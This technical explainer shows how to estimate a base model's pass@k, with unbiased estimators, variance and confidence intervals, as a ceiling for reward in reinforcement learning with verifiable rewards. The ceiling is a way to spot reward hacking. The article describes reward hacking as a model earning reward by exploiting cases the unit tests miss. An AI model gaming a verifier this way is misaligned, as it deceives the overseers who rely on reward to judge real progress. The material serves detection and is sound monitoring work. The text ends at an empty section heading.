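# Estimating a base model's pass@k as a ceiling on reinforcement learning reward

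## What a reward ceiling is and why it depends on k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding exercises with unit tests. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers marked right more probable. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models that made the method well known, were both trained this way.

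In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to earn reward without accomplishing the task, for instance by exploiting a case that the unit tests don't cover. Researchers call this reward hacking. Both reward hacking and real progress raise the training reward, so researchers can't tell them apart from a chart of the reward alone. A reward ceiling is a reference line for that chart. Researchers set it before training by measuring the share of training tasks the model can already solve when it gets k tries at each. If the reward later rises above that share, either the model has gained a new ability or it is earning some of its reward without solving the tasks.

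### Rewards, rollouts and pass@k

The base model, in what follows, is the model as it stands just before the reinforcement learning run in question. It may be a raw pretrained network or one that its developers have already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Each training task reaches the model as a prompt, and one complete output sampled for a prompt, reasoning included, is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so two rollouts on the same prompt usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. The verifier is the program that marks a rollout 1 or 0. (Some training set-ups add a bonus for correct formatting. That part of the reward has to come off before a comparison with any ceiling makes sense.)

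Every prompt then has a success probability p, the chance that the verifier accepts a single rollout. The average of p over all prompts is pass@1. If the model gets k independent tries at a prompt, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the average of this quantity over the prompts is pass@k, also known as coverage.

Mean training reward is a pass@1. At each step the algorithm samples rollouts from the current model (the policy), and the fraction that the verifier accepts estimates the policy's average success probability on the training prompts. The ceiling is the base model's pass@k, which counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. Suppose a base model has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0 on three prompts. Its pass@1 is about 0.32. With 64 tries it is almost certain to solve the first prompt,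 has a 96% chance of solving the second and cannot solve the third, so its pass@64 is about 0.65. For the training reward to reach 0.65, the trained model would have to solve the first two prompts almost every time it tried. The ceiling is therefore an upper limit but a poor forecast of the final reward, since a run without reward hacking can finish far below it.

### Why reward should stay under the ceiling

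The argument that base coverage limits reinforcement learning starts from how the training algorithms work. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the most common, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, often eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. It then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive result and lowers the probability of the rest. When all eight fail, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The model therefore starts to learn from a prompt only after it has solved it by chance. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for practitioners, calls the consequence an informal ceiling theorem: if the starting model has no chance of producing a correct solution, reinforcement learning will never find one.

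Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work out an idealized version exactly. They consider one prompt at a time and look for the output distribution that earns the most reward, less a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best distribution multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor and shrinks everything else in proportion, so that a success probability of p becomes

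e^β p / (1 − p + e^β p)

where β grows as the penalty weakens. With e^β equal to 9, a prompt at p = 0.1 moves to 0.5. As β grows further, any prompt with p above zero approaches certainty, while a prompt with p equal to zero stays at zero however long the training lasts. In this idealization the highest reward that a run can reach is the share of prompts with p above zero. Pass@k is the measurable stand-in for that share.

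In a real network, an update made for one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on others. The main evidence that the limit still roughly holds comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The mathematics comparison used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks that range from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition questions (AIME24). The paper repeats the comparison for code, on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and for mathematics problems that involve images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt without worked examples, with up to 128 tries per problem on the larger mathematics sets and up to 1,024 on the smallest.

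Across the benchmarks, the trained model was ahead with one try, but the base model caught up and then overtook it as k rose. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually lost its lead. Yue and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 AIME24 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In the part of LiveCodeBench they compared, the trained model solved only one problem that the base model did not. They also had both models answer two AIME24 problems and measured how likely the base model was to produce each answer. The trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to produce. They also read the reasoning behind some rare successes, and in most cases it appeared sound.

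Wu and colleagues reached a compatible result with more tries per question, in the thousands on most benchmarks. In six comparisons of models between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed 175 that its base model solved. On a graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate on a single try from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 tries the base and trained models both solved every instance.

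The base model's pass@k is not an absolute limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. In a talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and called discovering new strategies through reinforcement learning an open challenge. Some runs also legitimately exceed the base model's coverage, particularly those of agents that use tools over several turns, as *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found.

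### How far below the ceiling honest runs finish

Yue and colleagues also measured how far trained models fall short of the limit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept 821 more for testing. They defined the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They report a gap of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the test problems, though the scores in their table imply a slightly wider range, from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. In both ranges, the gap is large and differs little between algorithms.

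A reward ceiling depends on the base model's performance on the training problems. On these problems, the base model's pass@256 was 67.2%, and the six trained models had a pass@1 between 24.4% and 31.4%. A longer GRPO run reached a pass@1 of 42.5% after 450 steps, about 25 points below the base model's pass@256.

Practitioners use the same number. Roitman lists pass@256 as the "approximate ceiling for RL improvement" and advises against starting reinforcement learning when pass@64 is less than 1.5 times pass@1, because so little room for improvement remains. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) used the pass@64 of fine-tuned models to predict how they would rank after reinforcement learning, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90. This is some evidence that pass@k measures a model's potential, but it does not show that 64 or 256 is the right k for estimating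 the ceiling.

### Why the ceiling has no value until k is fixed

A language model chooses each token using softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues point out that every finite output the generation rules permit, including any correct solution, therefore has some chance of appearing. Sampling rules such as top-p are an exception because they discard the least likely tokens. If a single sample has a probability p above zero of being correct, the chance of at least one correct solution in k samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k, approaches 1 as k grows. Yue and colleagues grant that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. The limit from the idealized argument, the share of prompts with p above zero, is then close to 100% for nearly any model, and a ceiling of 100% doesn't rule out any level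 of reward. With k = 1, the ceiling is the base model's own pass@1, which any successful training run exceeds almost immediately.

Between those ends, whether a run looks suspicious can depend on k. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaged over the problems in five benchmarks. The base model's pass@k is 19.2% at k = 1, 38.6% at k = 4, 47.4% at k = 8 and 62.7% at k = 32. After GRPO training, its pass@1 is 42.6%. That is above the base model's pass@4 but below its pass@8, so the run looks suspicious against a ceiling at k = 4 and ordinary against one at k = 8.

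### Tying k to the training run

One defensible way to choose k is to match it to the number of rollouts that the run will sample for each prompt:

k ≈ (steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt at each step) ÷ number of training prompts

The algorithm comparison by Yue and colleagues used 2,000 training prompts and sampled 8 rollouts for each of 128 prompts per step. At that rate, 500 steps produce 512,000 rollouts, or 256 per prompt, spread over 32 visits. GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a prompt if none of its rollouts is correct, and pass@256 is the share of prompts that the base model would be expected to solve at least once in 256 rollouts. If the base model solves a prompt with probability p = 1/256 per rollout, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 256 rollouts. If p is ten times smaller, the chance is under 10%.

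This rule also helps interpret two figures that would otherwise mislead. Roitman gives pass@8 as the upper bound for GRPO with groups of eight, which is reasonable if the run visits each prompt once but too low if it returns to each prompt 32 times. DAPO keeps sampling until its batches contain useful prompts, and it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms in the comparison, so its matching k for the same number of steps is several times larger.

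The match would be exact only if each prompt had a model to itself and that model stayed at its base success rate until the first success. Neither is true, because learning carries over between prompts. The longer GRPO run by Yue and colleagues makes this visible, since they scored it on the held-out problems as well (the rollout counts follow from the formula above, and the scores are percentages):

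| Steps | Rollouts per training prompt | pass@1, training prompts | pass@1, held-out prompts | pass@256, training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 77 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 154 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 230 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 |

Over the first 150 steps, scores rose 14.9 points on the held-out prompts, which had no training rollouts, and 16.2 points on the training prompts. Over the next 300 steps, scores rose only 3.2 points on the held-out prompts but another 16.4 on the training prompts. At least in this run, learning was mostly general at first and later became mostly specific to the problems in the training set.

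Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a simple model of how the carry-over happens. A policy is a set of weights on solution strategies shared by all prompts, and training shifts weight towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. Suppose only one strategy works on a hard prompt. The base model uses it 2% of the time, and it succeeds on that prompt half the time, so the prompt starts at p = 0.01. If the strategy also does well on easier prompts, training on those might raise its weight to 40%, which would raise the hard prompt to p = 0.2 before the model had ever solved it in training. Setting k to the rollout count would then understate what the run can honestly achieve.

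Carry-over can also hurt. In Liu's model, a strategy that suits only a few prompts loses weight to the generally successful ones, and those few prompts get harder. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports similar losses in experiments. Ordinary GRPO lost prompts that the base model solved only rarely, where repeated sampling could find correct solutions but they were too sparse to appear reliably in the training groups. For such prompts, setting k to the rollout count overstates what the run will reach. The rollout count is a sensible default for k, but a careful comparison would also try values a few times smaller and larger.

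### Too tight and too loose

A ceiling is too tight when it lies below the reward that a run can reach without an exploit. The simplest cause is a small k, such as k = 4 in the Qwen3 example, but anything that makes the base model look weaker than it is has the same effect. A ceiling that is too tight causes false alarms. The team has to search rollouts for an exploit that does not exist, and may halt a healthy run or discard a good checkpoint. If false alarms are frequent, people stop paying attention to the alarm.

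If the ceiling is too loose, reward hacking can go unnoticed. In the 450-step run, the reward on the training prompts was about 42% and the ceiling was 67%. An exploit worth another 20 points would have raised the reward to about 62%, which is still below the ceiling. A larger k makes the ceiling looser, as do lucky guesses and verifier errors, which count as successes for the base model on problems it didn't solve. A ceiling that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too tight, because a false alarm leads someone to check the rollouts, while an undetected exploit becomes more probable with each training step.

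## The unbiased estimator of pass@k

Researchers can't observe a prompt's success probability directly, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of rollouts. The standard formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. Chen and colleagues drew 200 rollouts per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. Their formula corrects a fault in each of two simpler, more obvious methods.

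### Two obvious methods

The first method draws exactly k rollouts for each prompt and records a 1 if the verifier accepts any of them and a 0 otherwise. The chance of recording a 1 is the prompt's pass@k by definition, so the method is right on average but very noisy. One of the example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper asks for a function that decodes a scrambled string, and Codex solves it with probability 0.005. Its pass@100 is therefore 1 − 0.995^100, or 0.394. With 100 rollouts, the first method gives 1 about 39% of the time and 0 otherwise. It also discards information, because it records the same 1 whether one rollout succeeds or 99 do.

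The second method is to draw n rollouts, count the c that the verifier accepts, and put c/n in place of p:

1 − (1 − c/n)^k

The plug-in estimator, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average for k of 2 or more and every p strictly between 0 and 1, even though c/n is an unbiased estimate of p (its average over many repetitions equals p). The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply near p = 0 and then flattens, so when c/n is too high, the result rises by less than it falls when c/n is too low by the same amount. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average.

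On the string problem, the plug-in estimate of pass@100 averages 0.326 with 200 rollouts and 0.365 with 500, against a true value of 0.394. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. They also noted that a model's score can seem to improve merely because someone sampled it more. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show the same bias.

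For a reward ceiling, this bias is worse than noise of the same size. Random errors largely cancel when averaged over thousands of prompts, but the plug-in bias has the same sign on every prompt, so the estimated ceiling is too low. The bias is largest on prompts the base model rarely solves, which are also the ones that raise pass@k above pass@1.

### Averaging over every subset

Like the first method, the better estimator is unbiased, but it uses all n rollouts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives it as follows.

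1. Choose any k of the n rollouts, without looking at the results. They are k independent tries, so the first method applies to them: record 1 if at least one succeeded and 0 if all failed.
2. Do the same for every possible choice of k rollouts. There are C(n, k) such subsets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n.
3. Count the subsets that score 0. All their members must come from the n − c rejected rollouts, so there are C(n − c, k) of them.
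4. Average the scores. The share of subsets that score 0 is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and the rest score 1.

The estimate for the prompt is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

If fewer than k rollouts failed, every subset of k rollouts contains at least one success, so C(n − c, k) is zero and the estimate is 1.

Suppose one of four rollouts is accepted and k = 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain the accepted rollout, so the unbiased estimate is 0.5. The plug-in estimate is 1 − (3/4)^2, or 0.4375. As Chen and colleagues explain, the plug-in calculation is equivalent to drawing k rollouts from the pool with replacement, so it includes pairs in which the same failed rollout appears twice, even though such a pair contains only one distinct attempt.

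### Why it is unbiased and why nothing beats it

The derivation also shows that the estimator is unbiased. Each subset's score has an expected value of 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the average of the scores does too. The subsets overlap, so their scores are not independent, but the expected value of an average doesn't depend on independence.

Chen and colleagues prove it by algebra instead. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failing subsets is the sum, over i from 0 to n − k, of

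[C(n − i, k)/C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i)

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k rollouts. These add up to 1, so the expected share is (1 − p)^k.

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over repeated sampling, but any single estimate can be wrong. If the string problem yields one success in 200 rollouts, the unbiased estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, which is too high, while the plug-in estimate is 0.394, which is exactly right. But over a third of the time there are no successes, and both estimates are 0. The unbiased estimator has to overestimate in some cases to make up for these.

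Another unbiased estimate comes from splitting 200 rollouts into two batches of 100, applying the first method to each batch and averaging the two results. On the string problem, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the subset formula. No unbiased estimator based on the same n rollouts has a lower variance than the subset formula, whatever the value of p.

The success count c holds all the information about p, because once c is known, every order of successes and failures is equally likely, regardless of p. An estimator that depends on the order, as the two-batch one does, therefore includes noise unrelated to p. Averaging it over all the orders with the same c removes that noise without changing the expected value. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the formula this way, starting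 from the first k rollouts and averaging given c.

Every unbiased estimator leads to the same formula after this averaging. If two functions of c are both unbiased, their difference d(c) has an expected value of zero for every p. This expected value is the sum of d(i) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Dividing by (1 − p)^n turns the sum into a polynomial in p/(1 − p), and a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. So d(c) is zero for every c, and the two functions are the same.

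A similar argument shows that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k exceeds n. The probability of any particular sequence of n results is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial of degree at most n. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. With one rollout, for example, the expected value of any estimator is a straight line in p, and pass@2 is the curve 2p − p², so the two cannot agree at every p. Walder and Karkhanis take this result from a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov. It is still possible to estimate pass@k for k above n, but this requires extra assumptions about how p varies between prompts.

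### Computing the estimate

The counts in the formula become enormous. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58, and at n = 1,030 and k = 515 the count is too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by cancelling the common factors first, which leaves a product of c simple terms:

C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = product of (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n

In pseudocode:

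```
pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    require 1 <= k <= n
    if n - c < k: return 1
    all_fail = 1
    for i from n - c + 1 to n:
        all_fail = all_fail * (1 - k / i)
    return 1 - all_fail
```

The first line of the function is not in the original script, which starts by testing whether n − c is less than k. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, reprints that script. With 50 rollouts, no successes and k = 100, the original script returns 1, so a prompt that the model never solved counts as fully solved. Roitman gives an alternative that sums logarithms over k terms. That version needs the n − c test to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

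Suppose the verifier accepts 3 of 200 rollouts and k is 100. A subset of 100 fails only if all three accepted rollouts are among the 100 left out. The probability of that is 100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198, or 0.123, so the estimate is 0.877. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.985^100, or 0.779, almost ten percentage points lower. The table lists this case with three others, including one from Lee's *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025), where n = 10, and one from Roitman, where c = 50.

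| n | c | k | Subset formula | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 100 | 0.877 | 0.779 |
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 200 | 50 | 10 | 0.948 | 0.944 |

The two estimates nearly agree when k is a small fraction of n, and differ most when k is a large fraction of n and successes are few. At k = 1 both reduce to c/n. At k = n the only subset is the full set of rollouts, so the formula gives 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 if none did. This is the same as the first method and equally noisy, so it is better to draw more than k rollouts. The same n rollouts can also be used to estimate pass@k for every smaller k, so one round of sampling is enough to plot the whole curve from pass@1 to pass@n.

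The formula estimates pass@k for one prompt at a time, and the ceiling is the average of these estimates. Milletarì and Kundu point out that averaging the success rates first and then computing pass@k gives a different quantity. In the earlier example, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0, the average pass@64 is about 0.65, but the pass@64 computed from the average success rate of 0.32 is almost exactly 1. This mistake makes the ceiling too high, and drawing more rollouts does not fix it.

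### What the formula assumes

The proof assumes that the rollouts are independent. Fresh samples from the same prompt are independent, but an agent's successive attempts are not if it sees the results of earlier ones. *Seq@K* (2026) proposes a separate metric for that setting. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a cruder violation, in which n is the number of test cases run on a single submission instead of the number of rollouts. If a program passes one test out of ten, the formula with k = 5 gives 0.5, although a verifier that requires every test to pass would always reject the program.

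The success probability must also stay the same across a prompt's n rollouts, so they should all come from the same model, with the same prompt wording, sampling settings, token limit and verifier. Rollouts saved during reinforcement learning aren't a sample from the base model, because the policy changes at every step. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) shows that when the k tries come from k different agents, the right estimator is 1 minus the product of the agents' observed failure rates. This resembles the plug-in estimator, which raises one noisy failure rate to the power k, but it is unbiased because each failure rate comes from a separate set of runs and enters the product only once.

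Finally, researchers must choose n without regard to the results. It can differ between prompts, as long as the successes and failures don't determine when sampling stops. Stopping at the first success breaks this rule, even though one success is enough to show that the model can solve the prompt. In that case, c is 1 whenever the model succeeds, and n is the number of samples the success took.

Stopping at the first success makes the estimated ceiling too high. Suppose a researcher samples the string problem until the first success, up to a limit of 200 rollouts, and then applies the formula for k = 100. If the success comes on rollout 150, the formula gives 100/150, or 0.67. It would have given 0.5 if sampling had continued to 200 without another success. If the success comes within the first 100 rollouts, the original script returns 1. Over many repetitions, the estimates average about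 0.56, while the true pass@100 is 0.394. The relative error is even larger for pass@1, where the estimates average about five times the true value of 0.005.

Data collected this way still give an unbiased estimate of pass@k for any k up to the limit. The researcher records 1 if the first success came within k rollouts and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the first method. The subset formula has lower variance, but it requires the sampler to draw all n rollouts, even after a success.

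## How many samples and prompts a reliable estimate needs

An error of a few points in the ceiling can change whether a run looks suspicious, so a team needs to know the likely error before it compares the reward with the ceiling. The likely error depends on the number of rollouts per prompt, n, the number of prompts, m, and whether those prompts are the whole training set or a sample from it.

### Sampling noise on one prompt

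Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the estimate for a single prompt. Let h(c) = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) be the estimate when the verifier accepts c of n rollouts. The variance is the average of h(c)² over the possible values of c, minus the square of the true pass@k:

[sum over c from 0 to n of h(c)² × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c)] − [1 − (1 − p)^k]²

An equivalent formula of theirs makes it easier to see where the noise comes from. The estimate averages over all subsets of k rollouts, and two such subsets, picked at random, have r rollouts in common with probability C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k). The variance is the average, over r, of

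(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)

Two subsets with no rollouts in common add nothing to the noise in the estimate, because their scores are independent. Two subsets share k²/n rollouts on average, so a larger n reduces the noise by reducing this overlap.

If each shared rollout added the same amount to the variance, the total would be

k² p (1 − p)^(2k−1) / n

Walder and Karkhanis derive this approximation from a 1948 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding about averages over subsets. In their paper on *MaP*, a method for steadier evaluation during pretraining, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) get it by multiplying the variance of c/n by the squared slope of the pass@k curve. The approximation is never too high, because each further shared rollout adds slightly more than the one before. It is close when n is many times k, but poor when n is near k.

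The approximation peaks at p = 1/(2k), where it is about 0.18k/n. For k = 256, the noisiest prompts are those the base model solves about once in 500 tries. Their true pass@256 is about 39%, and whether the n rollouts include a success depends largely on chance. Prompts with p near zero add almost no noise, and neither do prompts with p above 0.03, since 256 tries nearly always include a success.

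Pass@k estimates have low variance on prompts the model often solves but can have high variance on prompts it rarely solves. Wang and colleagues' description of pass@k as a low-variance alternative to scoring a single output therefore holds only for some prompts. At p = 1/512, with k = 256 and n = 512, their formula gives a variance about 47 times that of a single output's score.

The table shows the standard error (the square root of the variance) for one prompt at k = 256, using the p that makes it largest for each n. The last column gives the 95% margin of error, 1.96 standard errors, for an average over 1,000 prompts that all have this p.

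| n | Standard error, exact | Standard error, approximate | Margin for 1,000 prompts, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.500 | 0.429 | ±3.1 points |
| 2k | 0.325 | 0.303 | ±2.0 points |
| 4k | 0.222 | 0.215 | ±1.4 points |
| 10k | 0.137 | 0.136 | ±0.9 points |

These figures depend almost entirely on the ratio n/k when k is more than about 20. Doubling n from k to 2k cuts the worst-case variance from 0.25 to 0.105, and each further doubling cuts it roughly in half.

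### The rule of 2k to 4k rollouts

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, reported worst-case margins of this kind for the benchmarks on which they tested diffusion language models, which need not generate tokens from left to right. With n = 128 rollouts per problem and k = 32 (n = 4k), the margin was ±1.4 points on MBPP (974 problems), ±3.4 on HumanEval (164 problems) and ±7.9 on a single year's AIME (30 problems). With n = 32 and k = 16 (n = 2k), it was ±2.0 points on MBPP and ±5.0 on HumanEval. They concluded that 2k to 4k rollouts per problem give a sufficiently stable estimate. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training with partial solutions as hints, also sets n to at least 2k.

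The rule suits sets of several hundred to a few thousand prompts. On 30 problems, even the upper end of the rule leaves a margin of almost 8 points, which is too wide for most comparisons. On 10,000 prompts, n = k already keeps the worst-case margin just under one point. Fang and colleagues note that real margins are smaller, since prompts rarely all have the worst-case p and many hard ones have a p of essentially zero. But their margins cover only the noise from sampling rollouts, not the error from choosing one set of prompts instead of another.

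### Prompts against rollouts

A benchmark score is usually meant to show how a model does on a wider class of problems. Pass@k on 500 competition problems, for example, is used to estimate performance on competition problems in general, and a different 500 would have given a different score. A reward ceiling applies only to the prompts in the training set. If a team samples answers to every training prompt, the choice of prompts adds no error. If it uses only some of them, it has to allow for the prompts it left out.

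Both cases fit one formula. Let M be the number of prompts in the training set and m the number sampled at random from it. Let B be the variance of the true pass@k values between prompts, and W the average sampling variance within a prompt. The variance of the estimated ceiling is then

[(1 − m/M) B + W] / m

When m = M, the term in B disappears. When M is much larger than m, the formula becomes (B + W)/m, the usual one for benchmarks. Adding rollouts per prompt reduces only W, while adding prompts reduces both terms.

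As an illustration, take a training set with the following mix of prompts, at k = 256:

| Share of prompts | Success probability p | True pass@256 | Sampling variance at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 or more | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ceiling is 63%, B is 0.190 and W is 0.016. If these 1,000 prompts are the whole training set, 512 rollouts per prompt give a margin of ±0.8 points. If they are a random sample from a much larger set, the margin is ±2.8 points, and unlimited rollouts on the same prompts would only reduce it to ±2.7.

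Confusing the two cases, or ignoring that attempts are grouped by task, produces badly wrong error bars. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and compute the standard error of the mean success rate. It is 0.073 if the tasks stand for a wider population, and the part due to chance in the attempts is 0.020. Treating all 400 attempts as independent tasks gives 0.025, which is wrong for both purposes. They add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. No variance formula will reveal the error from estimating the ceiling on only the first prompts in a file, or on those with the shortest answers.

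In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether a model's pass@k at large k falls below its base model's after reinforcement learning. To measure how the balance between prompts and rollouts affects this test when the prompts are a sample, Yang fitted distributions of success probabilities to real results, simulated new evaluations from them, and recorded the test's power, the chance that it detects a real loss. One case was DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model whose pass@256 was about one point below its base model's. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and about a million rollouts divided equally between the two models, the power was 0.88 for 4,000 prompts at n = 128 but 0.49 for 1,000 prompts at n = 512.

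Detecting somewhat smaller losses takes many more prompts and rollouts. ProRL-1.5B trailed its base model by 0.9 points at k = 256, and a test with 1,000 prompts, n = 256 and a 5% false-alarm rate had a 21% chance of detecting the loss. Raising that chance to 80% took 8,000 prompts and 4.1 million rollouts. The difficulty of detecting small losses weakens part of the evidence that base models overtake trained ones as k grows. Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. The base and trained models' curves visibly crossed in all four pairs, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair met Yang's standard for a real crossing, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of pairs tested. The reward ceiling doesn't depend on a crossing, however, because it limits the trained model's pass@1.

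Yang advises making n large enough to cover the largest k of interest and then using the remaining rollouts to sample more prompts. Suppose the training set has 2,000 prompts with the mix above and the budget is 512,000 rollouts. Sampling half of the prompts at n = 512 gives a margin of ±2.1 points, while sampling all of them at n = 256 gives ±0.9. For a ceiling, the advice applies only until every training prompt is in the sample. After that, only more rollouts per prompt can reduce the error.

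### Building a confidence interval

The most common error bar is the standard error over prompts, which is the standard deviation of the per-prompt pass@k estimates divided by the square root of m. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) plots error bars of this kind. The spread of the estimates includes both B and W, so the standard error is right for a random sample of prompts from a large pool. It is too wide when the estimate covers every prompt in the training set. In the 1,000-prompt example, it would give a margin of ±2.8 points instead of the correct ±0.8.

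A bootstrap over prompts is suitable in the same circumstances and does not assume a normal distribution:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the m in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average their pass@k estimates, leaving each prompt's estimate as it is.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the interval.

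A fully sampled training set needs an estimate of W alone. Let F be the share of subsets in which every rollout fails, C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). The expected value of F² is the sampling variance plus (1 − p)^(2k), and the same subset argument as before gives an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^(2k). The difference,

F² − C(n − c, 2k)/C(n, 2k)

is therefore an unbiased estimate of the prompt's sampling variance. Adding it up over prompts, dividing by m² and taking the square root gives the standard error of the ceiling. The calculation needs n to be at least 2k. The variance is a polynomial in p of degree 2k, so by Kolmogorov's theorem no unbiased estimate of it exists with fewer rollouts. This is a further reason to prefer 2k rollouts to k. With n = k, a team can still use the standard error over prompts as a cautious upper limit.

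#### Why normal approximations fail on small sets

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 assumes that the average is roughly normal and that the standard error itself is accurate. With thousands of prompts both assumptions are usually safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that with fewer than a few hundred data points such intervals are usually far too narrow. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.)

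Pass@k at large k makes the problem worse, because most of the noise comes from a few rarely solved prompts. Suppose the base model always solves 10 of 30 problems and solves each of the other 20 with probability 0.0002. Its true pass@256 is 36.7%. With 512 rollouts per problem, there is a 13% chance that none of the 20 hard problems is ever solved. The estimate is then 33.3%, the estimated sampling variance is zero, and the 95% interval is a single point that excludes the true value. Milletarì and Kundu warn that replacing p with c/n in their variance formula has the same effect, making a prompt with no successes appear to have no uncertainty.

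The estimates of both the ceiling and its variance are unbiased here, so bias does not cause the problem. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports the same problem when people score model outputs. Normal intervals contained the true value too rarely even though both estimates were unbiased, and the paper attributes part of the shortfall to the distribution of the variance estimates.

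#### Bands for a whole curve

A team may want to estimate the ceiling at several values of k from the same rollouts, such as half and twice the number of rollouts the run will sample per prompt. Each 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is higher than 5%. A simultaneous 95% band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time.

The usual correction for multiple tests, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% among the values of k. It is wasteful here, because estimates at neighbouring k come from the same rollouts and their errors are almost identical. Yang's method uses that similarity:

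1. Give each prompt a random weight from a standard normal distribution, and use the same weight at every k.
2. At each k, multiply each prompt's deviation from the average by its weight and add up the results. This produces a random error curve whose values at different k are correlated in the same way as the real errors.
3. Divide the curve by its standard error at each k and record the largest absolute value.
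4. Repeat thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values replaces 1.96 at every k.

In Yang's simulations, the bands contained the entire true curve about 95% of the time, even at k = n. The related one-sided test had a power of 0.22 in the ProRL case, compared with 0.11 using the Bonferroni correction. The method treats the prompts as a random sample, so the band and the standard error over prompts are both too wide when every prompt in the training set is sampled. A team that fixes a single k before sampling doesn't need a band.

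#### Bayesian intervals

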